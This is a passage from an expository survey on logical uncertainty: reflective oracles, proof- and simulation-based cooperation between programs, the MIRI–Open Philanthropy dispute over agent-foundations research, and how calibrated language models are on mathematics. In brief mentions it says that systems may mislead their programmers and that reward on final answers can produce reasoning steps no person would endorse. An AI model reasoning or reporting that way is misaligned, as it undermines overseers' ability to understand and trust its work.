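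The effect in this example depends on the agent's uncertainty about itself. Once it is sure it is in the first universe, it learns nothing more about the other player from its own move, and defecting looks better again. The connection lasts if the universes link the two choices directly, as when the players are exact copies in the same situation. Meulemans and colleagues use this case, the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma, to show why such an agent would cooperate.

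Their agents also start out somewhat inclined to expect other agents to be similar to them. Following Solomonoff, Meulemans and colleagues give more weight to universes with shorter descriptions. Two agents that run the same program take less space to describe than two with unrelated programs, because the description has to include the shared program only once.

The convergence result requires the agent to start with a *grain of truth*, meaning some positive weight on the true universe. With probability 1, the largest gap, across all future events, between the agent's probabilities and the true ones then shrinks to zero. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved the underlying theorem in 1962. It holds even if the world changes, so the world can include other agents that are still learning. A related result limits the total prediction error in proportion to the logarithm of 1/w, where w is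 the true universe's starting weight, so lowering that weight from one in a thousand to one in a million only doubles the limit.

Meulemans and colleagues prove that agents with a grain of truth come to play a "subjective embedded equilibrium", in which each agent does nearly as well as it can by its own beliefs, including beliefs about what its choices indicate about the other agents. But the convergence theorem covers only what happens in the true universe. By itself, it doesn't guarantee that an agent will correct its beliefs about actions it never takes there, which was the difficulty with the $10 bill.

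A grain of truth is also hard to get when agents model each other, because each agent's list has to include the policy that the other agent adopts by using its own list. Suppose the first agent's list leaves out the second agent's actual policy. Adding it changes the first agent's predictions and therefore its own policy. The second agent's list may not include this new policy, and adding it there changes the second agent's policy in turn.

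In 2015 Benya Fallenstein and colleagues resolved such loops with reflective oracles. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions like "does this program output 1 with a probability above one half?", even about programs that consult the oracle. A program might ask this about itself and then do the opposite. The oracle can answer at random when the probability is exactly one half. If it answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 half the time, so the oracle's answers are not wrong. Researchers also used reflective oracles to give ordinary Bayesian agents a grain of truth about each other, meaning that each agent assigns some probability to the other's actual behaviour. Meulemans and colleagues extend this to embedded agents. They also prove the existence of an alternative, the Reflective Universal Inductor, a predictor whose hypotheses can consistently include universes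 where the inhabitants use that same predictor.

This theory mostly assumes logical uncertainty away. The agent may not know which universe it is in, but for each universe it considers, it knows the probability of the next event, however long the calculation would take. An agent that knew exactly which program its opponent was running would therefore have nothing left to work out. The theory also relies on a reflective oracle, which no real program can consult. It describes what ideal predictors would come to believe about each other, but not how confident a bounded agent should be about an opponent whose code it has read but not run.

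### Cooperation by proof

Suppose the two players in the Prisoner's Dilemma are programs that can read each other's code before choosing. One such program, often called CliqueBot, cooperates only with exact copies of itself, so it never cooperates with a defector. But two CliqueBots that differ only in a code comment will defect against each other.

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies a program called FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove in Peano arithmetic (PA) that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. If everything PA proves is true, no opponent can defect while FairBot cooperates.

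It is less obvious what two FairBots do when they meet. Each seems to wait for a proof about the other, so one might expect both to give up and defect. In fact they cooperate. Let A be "the first FairBot cooperates" and B be "the second FairBot cooperates". The proof, which Barasz and colleagues credit to Vladimir Slepnev, has three steps:

- By the definition of FairBot, PA proves "if A is provable, then B" and "if B is provable, then A".
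- A proof of "A and B" would provide a proof of each. So PA proves "if 'A and B' is provable, then A and B".
- By Löb's theorem, PA proves "A and B".

The argument does not assume that the two programs have the same code, so FairBots written in different programming languages also cooperate. The argument works because FairBot needs a proof to cooperate. If a program instead cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect, the same theorem implies that two copies will defect against each other.

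Löb's theorem leads to the right choice here but led to the wrong one in the five-and-ten problem, because the two agents act differently when they find their proofs. The five-and-ten program proves a conditional about taking the $10 and then doesn't take it, so the conditional is true only because its condition is false. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) describes a relative of FairBot with the rule "cooperate if my cooperation implies cooperation from the opponent". When this program proves that implication, it does cooperate, so the condition is true and the opponent cooperates too.

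FairBot's weakness is that it cooperates with a program that always cooperates, and so gets 2 points where it could get 3. Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to fix this by also requiring a proof that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot searches for this second proof in PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent. Without that axiom, it couldn't prove that FairBot's search for a proof of cooperation would fail. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself, and defects against programs that always cooperate.

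### Putting a limit on the search

The original FairBot can search forever. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) studies a version that stops after checking all proofs of up to k characters. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what two copies would do, and none gave a correct answer with a valid argument. Most expected both searches to end without finding a proof. Critch proved that the copies cooperate if k is large enough.

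Critch's version of Löb's theorem covers a whole family of statements, one for each limit k. A single general proof works for every large limit, and applying it to a particular k lengthens the proof by little more than the number of digits in k. Even when k is 10¹⁰⁰, it has only 333 binary digits, so the proof easily fits within the limit. Critch also showed that differently written programs with different limits will cooperate, as long as each cooperates whenever it finds a short enough proof that the other will.

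"Large enough" could still be very large. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine 2026), a survey for mathematicians, lists finding an explicit threshold for k as an open problem. The proof search is also impractical, because an alphabet of 50 symbols gives about 10¹⁷⁰ strings of 100 characters, and a proof about two programs is likely to be much longer than 100 characters.

Researchers therefore prove what such programs would do instead of running them. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) does this in Lean 4, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Language-model agents wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines of code, but readers don't have to trust those agents, because Lean checks the proofs.

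One of the matches had been an open problem. In it, the bounded FairBot plays the program that cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" everywhere turns each program into the other and every proof into another proof of the same length, so the two programs must make opposite moves. Since FairBot never cooperates with a defector, it defects and the other program cooperates.

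In other matches, the result is still unknown. Duclaux and colleagues describe a program that defects only if it can prove that its opponent is one particular rival. Against FairBot, its proof search fails and it cooperates. A reader can infer this because FairBot isn't the rival and the proof system never proves anything false. But to cooperate, FairBot must prove that this search fails, and the proof may be too long for FairBot's limit. Whether it fits depends on an unsolved question about how many symbols it takes to prove that a system can't derive a contradiction in n symbols or fewer.

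If the proof doesn't fit, FairBot defects against a program that was going to cooperate. The failure earns it an extra point in this match, but it also shows that an agent that strictly requires proof can fail to answer a question that is easy to settle with an informal argument.

### Cooperation by simulation

Instead of using proofs, a program could simulate its opponent. If both programs do this, each simulates the other simulating it, and neither finishes. In 2019, Caspar Oesterheld proposed a program that avoids this problem. It cooperates with a small probability ε without simulating its opponent, and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies what the opponent does.

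When two of these programs meet, one of the nested simulations eventually cooperates without running a simulation of its own. The program running that simulation cooperates in response, and so does every program above it. With ε at 5%, each program runs an average of 19 nested simulations before the chain stops. An opponent that always defects gets 3 points in 5% of games and 1 point in the rest, for an average of 1.1, which is less than the 2 it would have got by cooperating.

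Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, consider simulating the opponent more practical than searching for proofs about it. If the opponent is a large neural network, proving anything about its output may be difficult or impossible, but one can still run it.

With more than two players, the simulations may never stop. If each program simulates two others with a probability of 95%, each simulation starts 1.9 new ones on average, and the total can grow without end. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving the programs a sequence of random numbers that determines how deep the simulations can go. Every simulated program gets a lower depth limit than the program that runs it, so the process stops. If all the players share the same random sequence, their programs can sustain almost any result that gives each player more than the others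 could limit it to. Cooper and colleagues prove that, without shared randomness, simulation can't achieve every result that comparing source code can.

### When neither method gives an answer

An agent doesn't need a probability for what its opponent will do if it can prove or simulate the answer. Proof is enough when the opponent's code is simple or was written so that others can prove things about it. Simulation is enough when there are few players and running the opponent many times takes little compute. Levine points out that an agent facing an unfamiliar program may need graded confidence before any proof is available. He suggests logical induction as one precise account of how to update that confidence, though its guarantees don't cover a single program at a particular time.

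Duclaux and colleagues tested programs that each receive a probability distribution over which of eight programs they are facing. Each program works out which of the eight it would cooperate with if it knew their identity, and it cooperates if their combined probability reaches a set threshold. With an 80% threshold and information based on how similarly programs behaved, every equilibrium was mutual defection when the information removed 47% of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity. At 48%, full cooperation became possible, and every simulated population reached it. This is a good case for graded beliefs about which program the opponent is, but when a program's decision depends on what a possible opponent would do, it still settles that by proof or simulation.

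An agent that can't settle this in either of these ways needs more than a probability that its opponent will cooperate. Suppose the agent thinks this probability is p whether it cooperates or defects. Cooperating then earns 2p points on average and defecting earns 1 + 2p, so the agent should defect however high p is. Cooperation can be worthwhile only if the opponent's move depends on the agent's. Let a be the probability that the opponent cooperates if the agent does, and b the probability that it cooperates if the agent defects. Cooperating earns 2a on average and defecting earns 1 + 2b, so cooperating is better only if a exceeds b by more than 50 percentage points.

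Calibration matters because an agent that overestimates the gap will cooperate with programs that exploit it, and an agent that underestimates the gap will miss chances to cooperate. But an agent that always cooperates never finds out whether its estimate of b is right, just as the optimiser never found out what happens on the left. The agent could explore by defecting occasionally, although a program that reads its code might respond to that too. It could also watch how the program treats other agents that defect, but this helps only if the program would treat them all the same way.

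## The dispute over whether AI safety needs this theory

Much of the work on logical inductors, trustworthy successors and cooperation by proof came from researchers at MIRI, which depends on donations. In 2016 and 2017 the Open Philanthropy Project, a potential donor, tried to work out whether this research was likely to make advanced AI safer. Its advisers mostly doubted that it would. Nate Soares, who then ran MIRI, answered them in detail, and both sides published much of the argument. The dispute was over the theory claim, that people need a theory of probabilities for logical facts to build or trust advanced AI.

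### Why MIRI chose the topic

Soares and Fallenstein applied four tests when they chose problems for MIRI's agenda. A problem had to be one that people could make progress on immediately, that few others were working on, that mattered for making AI safe and not just more capable, and that people couldn't safely leave to AI systems. They left out program verification, which they considered crucial, because many researchers were already studying it.

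Some researchers thought work on logical uncertainty would be hard to delegate to AI systems. An AI system with poor vision could still do good research on computer vision, and people could see whether the results worked. But if nobody understood probability theory, people would have trouble even stating what they wanted when they asked a system to find good ways of revising its confidence in claims.

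Soares and Fallenstein compared their theory to the theory behind computer chess, and didn't expect to run it as a program. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine, could not be a machine, because each step in a calculation follows necessarily from the last, while no move in chess follows necessarily from the position. The Turk did have a man inside, but Poe was wrong that a machine couldn't play chess. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal chess player that searches the whole tree of moves and replies. No computer can do this, but the idea makes clear what a practical chess program approximates. Soares and Fallenstein thought it would be hard to justify confidence in a chess program's shortcuts without this ideal. They wanted a similar foundation for general intelligence, and they saw a gap in the existing tools, because game theory,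 standard probability theory and Bayesian networks all assume logical omniscience.

They accepted that engineers have often built things before anyone had a theory of them, but argued that certain insights have to come before building when mistakes could kill people.

Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, gave a broader reason. He described the whole problem of AI as finding an input that makes a certain function's output large, where the input is the agent's next action and the output is how good the universe will be if the agent takes it. Someone who had this function written out in full would still have to work out its values, much as a chess player who knows the rules still has to find a good move. He also more or less agreed that uncertainty about the physical world is mostly logical, consisting of uncertainty about what the laws of physics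 imply and uncertainty about where in the universe one is.

This shows that one can describe every decision as a problem of logical uncertainty, but not that the description helps. The mechanic with the rattling engine would still mostly need facts about the engine.

### The 2016 reviews

Open Philanthropy found MIRI's work especially difficult to evaluate, so it had seven computer science professors, one graduate student and its four technical advisers review five papers. *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), published by Open Philanthropy, contains the reviews of three of the papers. Two of those three presented separate MIRI methods, one for respecting logical relationships and one for learning frequencies, which logical induction later combined.

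One outside reviewer was enthusiastic about the general area but not about the paper on logical relationships. A person who has to decide soon can use only the program's early answers, and the reviewer suspected that no program could tell, in general, how far these were from the final ones. The running time was also doubly exponential, growing roughly like 2^(2^n), which is about 4 billion steps at n = 5 and 18 billion billion at n = 6. Another reviewer wanted natural examples in which the method gave sensible probabilities and earlier methods didn't.

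The paper on frequencies got worse reviews. One reviewer thought a competent graduate student could derive its main results in a day or two. Another found mistakes in the proofs, though they were probably fixable. The same reviewer called it "rather intriguing if not self-defeating" to assume unlimited computing power in a study of what to do when computing power is limited.

Soares replied that the existing ideals of induction, such as Solomonoff's, are not computable at all, so a doubly exponential program was progress. He agreed that neither paper was compelling alone, and said their value was that they had led to logical induction. This is a good defence of the papers as first steps, but it doesn't help the person who has to decide soon.

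An adviser who reviewed the first paper agreed that an AI system with pathological reasoning could be extremely dangerous, but thought systems were more likely to become unsafe in other ways. The adviser preferred research on methods already in use, such as Q-learning, in which a program learns from rewards how valuable each action is. Q-learning tends to overestimate these values because it takes the highest of several noisy estimates. If two actions are both worth 0 and the program's estimate of each is equally likely to be 1 or −1, the higher estimate is 1 three times out of four, so it averages 0.5. A later method, double Q-learning, chooses the action with one set of estimates and values it with another, which brings the average back to 0. Soares agreed that such research was worthwhile, but expected the machine learning community to do it without MIRI.

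Another adviser gave an argument from machine learning for studying logical uncertainty. Statistical guarantees usually assume that the truth is among the hypotheses a learning system considers, and it's hard to reason about what happens when it isn't. One remedy is to include a huge range of hypotheses, such as all programs up to some length. But then nobody can compute what most of them predict, so the system has to use shortcuts, and the guarantees no longer apply. A theory of logical uncertainty might restore some of them. The adviser wasn't fully persuaded, because even a huge range can miss the truth in some subtle way, and preferred designing systems that tolerate such mistakes.

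When Open Philanthropy asked how promising the two papers were as safety research, the advisers' answers ranged from "no special claim to relevance" to "less promising than usual". Before the reviews, Soares had put the chance of a lukewarm response from outside reviewers at 60% for the first paper and 57% for the second. He also gave a 45% chance that the first paper would be rated poorly for its importance to AI risk, which he considered the most likely result.

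Soares guessed that the real disagreement was about how hard it would be to make advanced AI safe without a principled understanding of how it reasons. He was also more hopeful than the advisers that basic research could change what kind of advanced AI is developed first. Reviewers can't settle either question by evaluating a mathematics paper.

An abstract of Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2016) reports a consensus that MIRI's work was unlikely to be useful if deep learning, the training of large neural networks, produced transformative AI within 20 years. Open Philanthropy still gave MIRI $500,000. Its reasons included MIRI's early work in explaining the problem of giving AI the right values, and the chance that MIRI's research would improve.

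### Dewey's estimate

In 2017, Daniel Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, published his own assessment of all the research MIRI called "highly reliable agent design". This includes logical uncertainty, decision theory, Vingean reflection and how an agent should model a world that contains it. Dewey estimated a roughly 20% chance that this research would significantly help people build aligned AI, meaning AI that does what its designers intend, if it matured while people did relatively little other safety research. He lowered the estimate to about 10% after allowing for other safety research. He gave no separate estimate for logical uncertainty.

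His main reason was that he knew of no case where a complete description of good reasoning, derived from a few axioms, had helped anyone predict, explain or fix a fault in an AI system. He took MIRI to be looking for descriptions of this kind. The closest examples were Solomonoff's theory of induction and AIXI, an ideal agent based on it. Two accomplished researchers had told him that AIXI inspired their work, but he thought inspiration was a much weaker benefit than the one MIRI was hoping for.

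Dewey also doubted that the theory would fit machine learning. Even if a neural network that predicts its next input can be described as an approximation of Solomonoff's ideal predictor, that description might not help anyone understand how the network works or when it will fail. Making the theory practical would require approximations, which might lose the properties that made the theory attractive.

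Few AI researchers supported the research, though some supported other parts of MIRI's work, and he counted this against it. He admitted that this kind of evidence can mislead. Few philosophers had taken up MIRI's decision theory either, though he thought it was a real advance in philosophy.

Dewey also argued that a different approach looked better, which was to train a system to reason in ways that match human examples or that people approve of. A very harmful decision would then have to come from a series of steps that people would endorse. He hoped such systems could also learn to be calibrated or cautious, so that they would consult people in unfamiliar situations. So he wanted something close to what the representational claim describes, but he expected to get it by training and by studying calibration directly.

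He conceded that logical uncertainty, a part of MIRI's agenda, might turn out to be necessary for reliability, although he thought this unlikely. And 10% was enough for him to want to fund some of the work, since hardly anyone else would, and to think MIRI was about the right size.

In the comments, one reader questioned whether a theory has to describe a whole system to be useful. Programs that run at the same time can corrupt each other's data or wait for each other forever. Engineers use a formal language called temporal logic to state requirements such as "a process that asks for access eventually gets it", and then check a design against them. Temporal logic doesn't cover how fast the program runs or what its screens look like. A theory of logical uncertainty might similarly help with one part of an AI system. The comparison is a good answer to the demand for complete descriptions, but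 engineers already knew which failures they wanted temporal logic to prevent.

### Soares's reply

Soares wrote that MIRI worked on logical uncertainty because any system that reasons realistically about the physical world has to handle both logical and empirical uncertainty. MIRI did not have a particular disaster in mind that would happen if developers didn't understand logical uncertainty. But if they understood only empirical uncertainty, he expected them to settle many important design questions by guesswork and trial and error.

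Soares also corrected Dewey's summary of MIRI's case, which said that even minor mistakes are likely to be catastrophic. He expected any large program to contain harmless bugs, and he didn't think people would need to prove an advanced AI safe before running it. If its design had a serious flaw, he thought it most likely wouldn't work. He worried about choices that look small at the time but are very hard to undo. For example, in the early 1970s the designers of the programming language C marked the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length. A program that misses the marker can read or write past the end of the text, and decades later this was still a major source of security holes. Soares imagined a careful team that could tell its system was misaligned but couldn't work out how to fix it in a reasonable time.

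As for precedent, he thought AIXI had had little influence partly because it combines ideas that AI researchers were already using. He preferred to compare MIRI's work to the use of Bayesian justifications in machine learning. For example, a programmer who fits a model to data often adds a penalty for large parameters, because it tends to improve predictions. Suppose the data alone suggest that a parameter w is 10. With a penalty of 4w², the programmer minimises

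(10 − w)² + 4w²

and gets w = 2. This is also the answer from Bayes' theorem for someone who, before seeing the data, expected w to follow a bell curve around zero with a quarter of the variance of the noise. A programmer who knows this can see what the penalty assumes, and when it would be a mistake. Soares expected a good model of reasoning under logical uncertainty to be useful in similar ways. It might, for instance, show what a system is assuming when it stops a calculation early and guesses.

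The comparison is reasonable, but it supports only a modest claim. Programmers often choose the penalty's size by trying several values and keeping the one that best predicts new data. Bayes' theorem helps them understand what they're doing, but many would manage without it.

Dewey asked for an example of a foreseeable failure that the research would address. According to Rice and Manheim, Soares answered that the research was expected to "help in a gestalt way with many different known failure modes", such as systems that mislead their programmers, and that there was usually no simple match between a research problem and a failure. That may be true of most basic research, but it makes the case for this research hard to test. If no particular failure would show that developers needed the theory, years without failures wouldn't show that the theory was unnecessary.

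### Four arguments for the same research

*Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path* (Rice and Manheim, 2022) found that people had defended MIRI's agenda with four different arguments, and that it was often unclear which one they meant.

| Argument | What it claims | Replies |
|---|---|---|
| Incidental utility | The research does some good for safety, though other research may do more | It could also speed up the development of dangerous AI |
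| Deconfusion | People can't make advanced AI safe while they are so confused about reasoning and agency, and this research reduces the confusion | Other research may reduce it too, and an inexact theory is too remote from real systems to help |
| Precise specification | An exact theory would let people build at least one advanced AI that they understand | Good reasoning may be too messy for an exact theory, or real systems may be unable to use one |
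| Prediction | An exact theory would let people predict roughly what any AI will do, however its developers made it | The same |

All of these except incidental utility include the claim that people can't make smarter-than-human AI safe without the research. Rice and Manheim found no one at MIRI who defended the prediction argument, but John Wentworth, an independent researcher, did. He compared the theory he wanted to statistical mechanics, the physics of large numbers of particles. The laws of quantum mechanics already determine how a gas behaves, but nobody can do the calculation. Statistical mechanics gives useful predictions without it. That is successful reasoning under logical uncertainty in the broad sense, but it doesn't require a general method for assigning probabilities to sentences.

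The classification shows that Dewey and Soares were partly arguing about different things. Rice and Manheim read Dewey as objecting to precise specification and quote Soares as a defender of deconfusion. AIXI's failure to improve any real system is good evidence against expecting an exact theory to serve as a blueprint, but weaker evidence against the hope that theory will make people less confused, as Bayes' theorem did for the programmer with the penalty. An argument from deconfusion also has to show that people can't make AI safe without the theory. Soares's best example supports only incidental utility, because the programmer could have managed by trial and error.

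### The later grants, and MIRI's change of course

In October 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, much more than before (*Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017*, 2017). MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017) quotes Open Philanthropy's explanation, which gives a very positive review of logical induction as one reason. The reviewer was a machine learning researcher interested in AI safety, with an outstanding reputation in the field and with at least one of Open Philanthropy's close advisers. Open Philanthropy had previously found nobody with comparable qualifications who was as excited about MIRI's technical work. It said it wouldn't generally make such a grant to a lab for this reason alone. In February 2019 it gave MIRI another $2.65 million over two years (Open Philanthropy, 2019).

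The review weakened one of Dewey's reasons, the lack of support among AI researchers, but it added only one supporter. The review is better evidence that logical induction was good research than that AI safety depends on it. The 2016 advisers had treated those as separate questions.

MIRI later moved away from the work. In 2018 it announced new research directions that involved more engineering, and kept most of the results private. In 2020 it reported that these directions had not gone well. By 2024 it had made policy and public communication its priorities, because its leaders thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares argue that companies train AI systems without understanding what they have made, and that governments should stop the development of superintelligence.

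Soares's view of the problem has therefore changed little since 2016, but he now proposes a different solution. He no longer expects researchers to develop a theory of reasoning before the systems that need it exist. Open Philanthropy's advisers had a similar fear about deep learning. Others still take the theory seriously, including Levine in his 2026 survey for mathematicians.

Events since 2017 have mostly supported Dewey's doubts about whether the theory would apply. The leading AI systems of 2026 are built with deep learning, and even the self-rewriting agents of Zhang and colleagues rely on tests instead of proofs. Russell and Wefald's theory of thinking with limited time is a partial exception to his point about precedent, because De Sabbata and colleagues used it in training to improve real language models. But it made the models more efficient rather than safer, and it needed no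 probabilities for arbitrary mathematical sentences.

The same events are less favourable to Dewey's alternative. Language models learn a great deal about reasoning from human writing, but his argument that this would be safe depended on people endorsing each step. Developers also train reasoning models by rewarding correct final answers, which a model can reach through steps that no person would approve of or even understand.

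## Language models that do mathematics

Language models now settle open problems in mathematics, and they were built without a theory of logical uncertainty, so they are a direct test of the representational claim. If strong reasoners need calibrated, roughly coherent probabilities for logical facts, these models should have acquired some in training.

### Where they stand in autumn 2026

FrontierMath is a set of very hard maths problems from Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model of that name scored 98% on Tier 4, the hardest level. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* discloses that OpenAI paid for the benchmark and could see 28 of the 48 original Tier 4 problems. There is no sign that this access helped GPT-5.4 Pro, an earlier model, which solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of the others.

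Unsolved problems are a harder test. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) presented 68 problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or studied, all still open in August 2026. The model must write a computer-checkable proof or disproof in Lean, on a budget of $300 per problem. Astra solved two of the 68, and four other leading models solved none. With larger budgets and repeated attempts, Astra solved three more. By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 between them, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Less prominent conjectures are easier. Adamczewski's *OEIS Open* (2026) reports that models resolved 147 of 492 conjectures from an online encyclopaedia of number sequences, at no more than $50 an attempt.

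Many of the Erdős solutions came from OpenAI, which on 6 October published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* says the model had worked on about 4,000 problems. Within a day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results came with Lean proofs.

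A Lean proof guarantees only the statement written in Lean, which may differ from the one in the accompanying paper. In September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* describes a study by Anders Hansen's team at Cambridge, which found that the solution's Lean code doesn't match its paper. Hansen thinks the code contains a solution, but a different one from the paper's.

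### How to measure a model's confidence

A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token before it writes one. If the answer to a question is a single token, that token's probability can serve as the model's confidence in the answer. This works badly for proofs, because the same proof can be worded in very many ways, and each wording has a tiny probability even if the proof is sound.

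A simpler method is to ask the model to state a percentage. One can also ask the model the same question many times, with some randomness in its output, and count how often the answers agree. If 15 answers out of 20 are "17", the confidence in 17 is 75%. But this method assigns 100% confidence to a wrong answer if the model makes the same mistake every time.

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error. Researchers group the answers by confidence, find the gap between the average confidence and the share of correct answers in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each by the group's share of all answers. Suppose a model gives 90% confidence to six answers, of which three are correct, and 60% to four answers, of which three are correct. The gaps are 40 and 15 percentage points, and the calibration error is 0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × 15 = 30 points.

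*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a model can get a calibration error of zero by giving every answer the same confidence, equal to its overall accuracy. That confidence doesn't help anyone tell right answers from wrong ones. Researchers therefore also measure ranking, which is the chance that a random correct answer got a higher confidence than a random wrong one, counting ties as half. Random confidences would score 50% on average. The model in the example scores 37.5% because it gave higher confidence on the questions it did worse on.

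### Questions with known answers

In 2022 Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic found that large models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format. Calibration was much worse on questions that models mostly got wrong, such as those in Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions in many subjects, with more in mathematics than in any other. When it came out in early 2025, the leading models answered fewer than a tenth of the questions correctly, and their calibration errors were above 70 points. Models have improved greatly on it since.

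*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) gives figures for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, on five sets of competition problems. On the 2025 AIME, an American competition, the model got every question wrong and had a calibration error of 64.5 points. When every answer is wrong, the calibration error equals the average confidence, so the model was on average about 65% confident in its wrong answers. Reinforcement learning improved its accuracy on all five sets and its calibration on four, but its lowest calibration error on any set was still 35 points.

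Some stronger models do far better. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) had models fill gaps in proofs and rate their confidence. At the highest confidence level, the calibration error was under 1 point for GPT-5.2 and 5 points for Claude Opus 4.5, though Opus was off by 22 points at its worst level. Other capable models were too unreliable at high confidence for their ratings to serve as a safeguard. The study concludes that calibration doesn't come from size and reasoning skill alone, and that the three best-calibrated models almost certainly had some training that tied confidence to correctness. The first conclusion is a fair reading of the results, but the second is a guess about training that companies keep private.

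### Training a model to state its chances

Calibration training can use the squared error that Silver and colleagues used for AlphaZero's value estimates. Damani and colleagues proposed a reward of this kind for language models. Let z be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't, and let c be the confidence the model states. The reward is

z − (c − z)²

As with AlphaZero's estimates, the average penalty is smallest when c equals p, the true chance that the answer is correct. The average reward is then p², so finding answers that are more likely to be right also increases the model's reward. If an answer is right 60% of the time, stating 60% gives an average reward of 0.36, while stating 100% gives 0.20. If only correctness were rewarded, the average reward would be the same in both cases.

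*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) reports that training that rewarded justified confidence turned most of a model's errors into low-confidence ones. Confident errors became more than ten times rarer, and accuracy didn't fall. The study also concludes from the model's internal layers that the relevant signal existed before this training, which mainly taught the model to put it into words.

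This is evidence for both sides. The model could solve problems before its stated confidence was well calibrated, so it didn't need calibrated statements to solve them. But if the signal was already there, learning to reason may have produced it. In that case, a poor stated percentage is weak evidence about what the model's reasoning uses.

### Eighty-seven open conjectures

*DirEAG* (2026) tests a way to combine a model's stated confidence across several attempts. It notes that the strongest models may make too few mistakes on standard arithmetic questions for anyone to measure their calibration. Open conjectures don't have this problem.

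*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega et al., 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra on open conjectures in geometric analysis, which studies curved spaces with differential equations. On 12 August 2026, the model listed 100 conjectures that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and gave a probability for each. Several instances of it then worked on them until 1 September, searching the literature and running computations. The researchers removed eight conjectures that someone had already settled and five with faulty statements. They checked the model's solutions in Lean, though some of the proofs take geometric facts as given because Lean's library doesn't yet contain them.

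| Stated chance of settling it | Conjectures | Average stated chance | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 2 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 1 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 3 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 3 |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0 |
| All | 87 | 61.7% | 9 |

The model's stated probabilities imply about 54 solutions, but it found nine. Its calibration error was 51 points, and its average squared error was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by giving 50% every time. But its ranking score was 71%, so its probabilities were still informative about which problems it could solve. According to Khaitan and colleagues, the model repeatedly treated a plausible reduction of a problem as a full proof. For example, it reduced the conjecture it rated at 90% to a set of inequalities that it couldn't establish.

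The request may have inflated the model's probabilities. The model had to supply 100 conjectures with a chance of at least 50%, and if it knew of only 20, it could comply only by overstating the other 80. Repeating the experiment with conjectures chosen by someone else would help test this. The request seems unlikely to explain the whole gap, though, since the model could have put the doubtful conjectures at 50%, and those it rated in the eighties also fell far short.

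A good ranking is enough to decide which conjectures to try first, but deciding when to stop also requires realistic probabilities. Suppose an attempt costs $300 and a solution is worth $1,000, so an attempt is worthwhile if the chance of success is above 30%. The model rated all 87 conjectures above 30%, but trying them all would cost $26,100 and produce solutions worth $9,000. Trying only the nine rated at 80% or more would cost $2,700 and produce solutions worth $3,000. A user could correct the probabilities using the model's record, by reading "82%" as something like 35% or 40%, without the model itself becoming better calibrated.

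### Whether a conjecture is true

These probabilities are about whether the model would settle a conjecture, which depends on the model's abilities as well as on mathematics. A logical inductor's prices are closer to estimates of how likely the conjecture is to be true.

Experts themselves misjudged such questions in 2026. Erdős's unit-distance conjecture gives a limit on how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Boldt (2026), in *Explanations, Prompts, and Formalizations*, notes that mathematicians widely believed it until a language model found a counterexample in May. In October, OpenAI announced a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a claim about how slow certain computations must be. Researchers had long assumed it was true. A model that had learned the prevailing opinion from mathematical writing would presumably have given both claims a high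 probability.

A fair test would need statements that were settled after the model's training ended. Epoch's Erdős problems could provide such a test. The latest published training cutoff among the models Epoch has evaluated is June 2026, before any of the 17 solutions. One could ask these models for the probability that each statement is true and compare their answers with the results. Seventeen is a small sample, though, and the first problems solved may not be typical, because a false statement with a simple counterexample can be much quicker to settle than a true one with a long proof.

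*Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) gives a hint of this. A model worked on 200 randomly chosen conjectures and proposed 70 counterexamples and 55 proofs, not all of which passed a check by another model. The study also assessed whether each counterexample was a case the conjecture was meant to exclude, which would show that the conjecture was badly worded rather than false.

### Do a claim and its negation add up?

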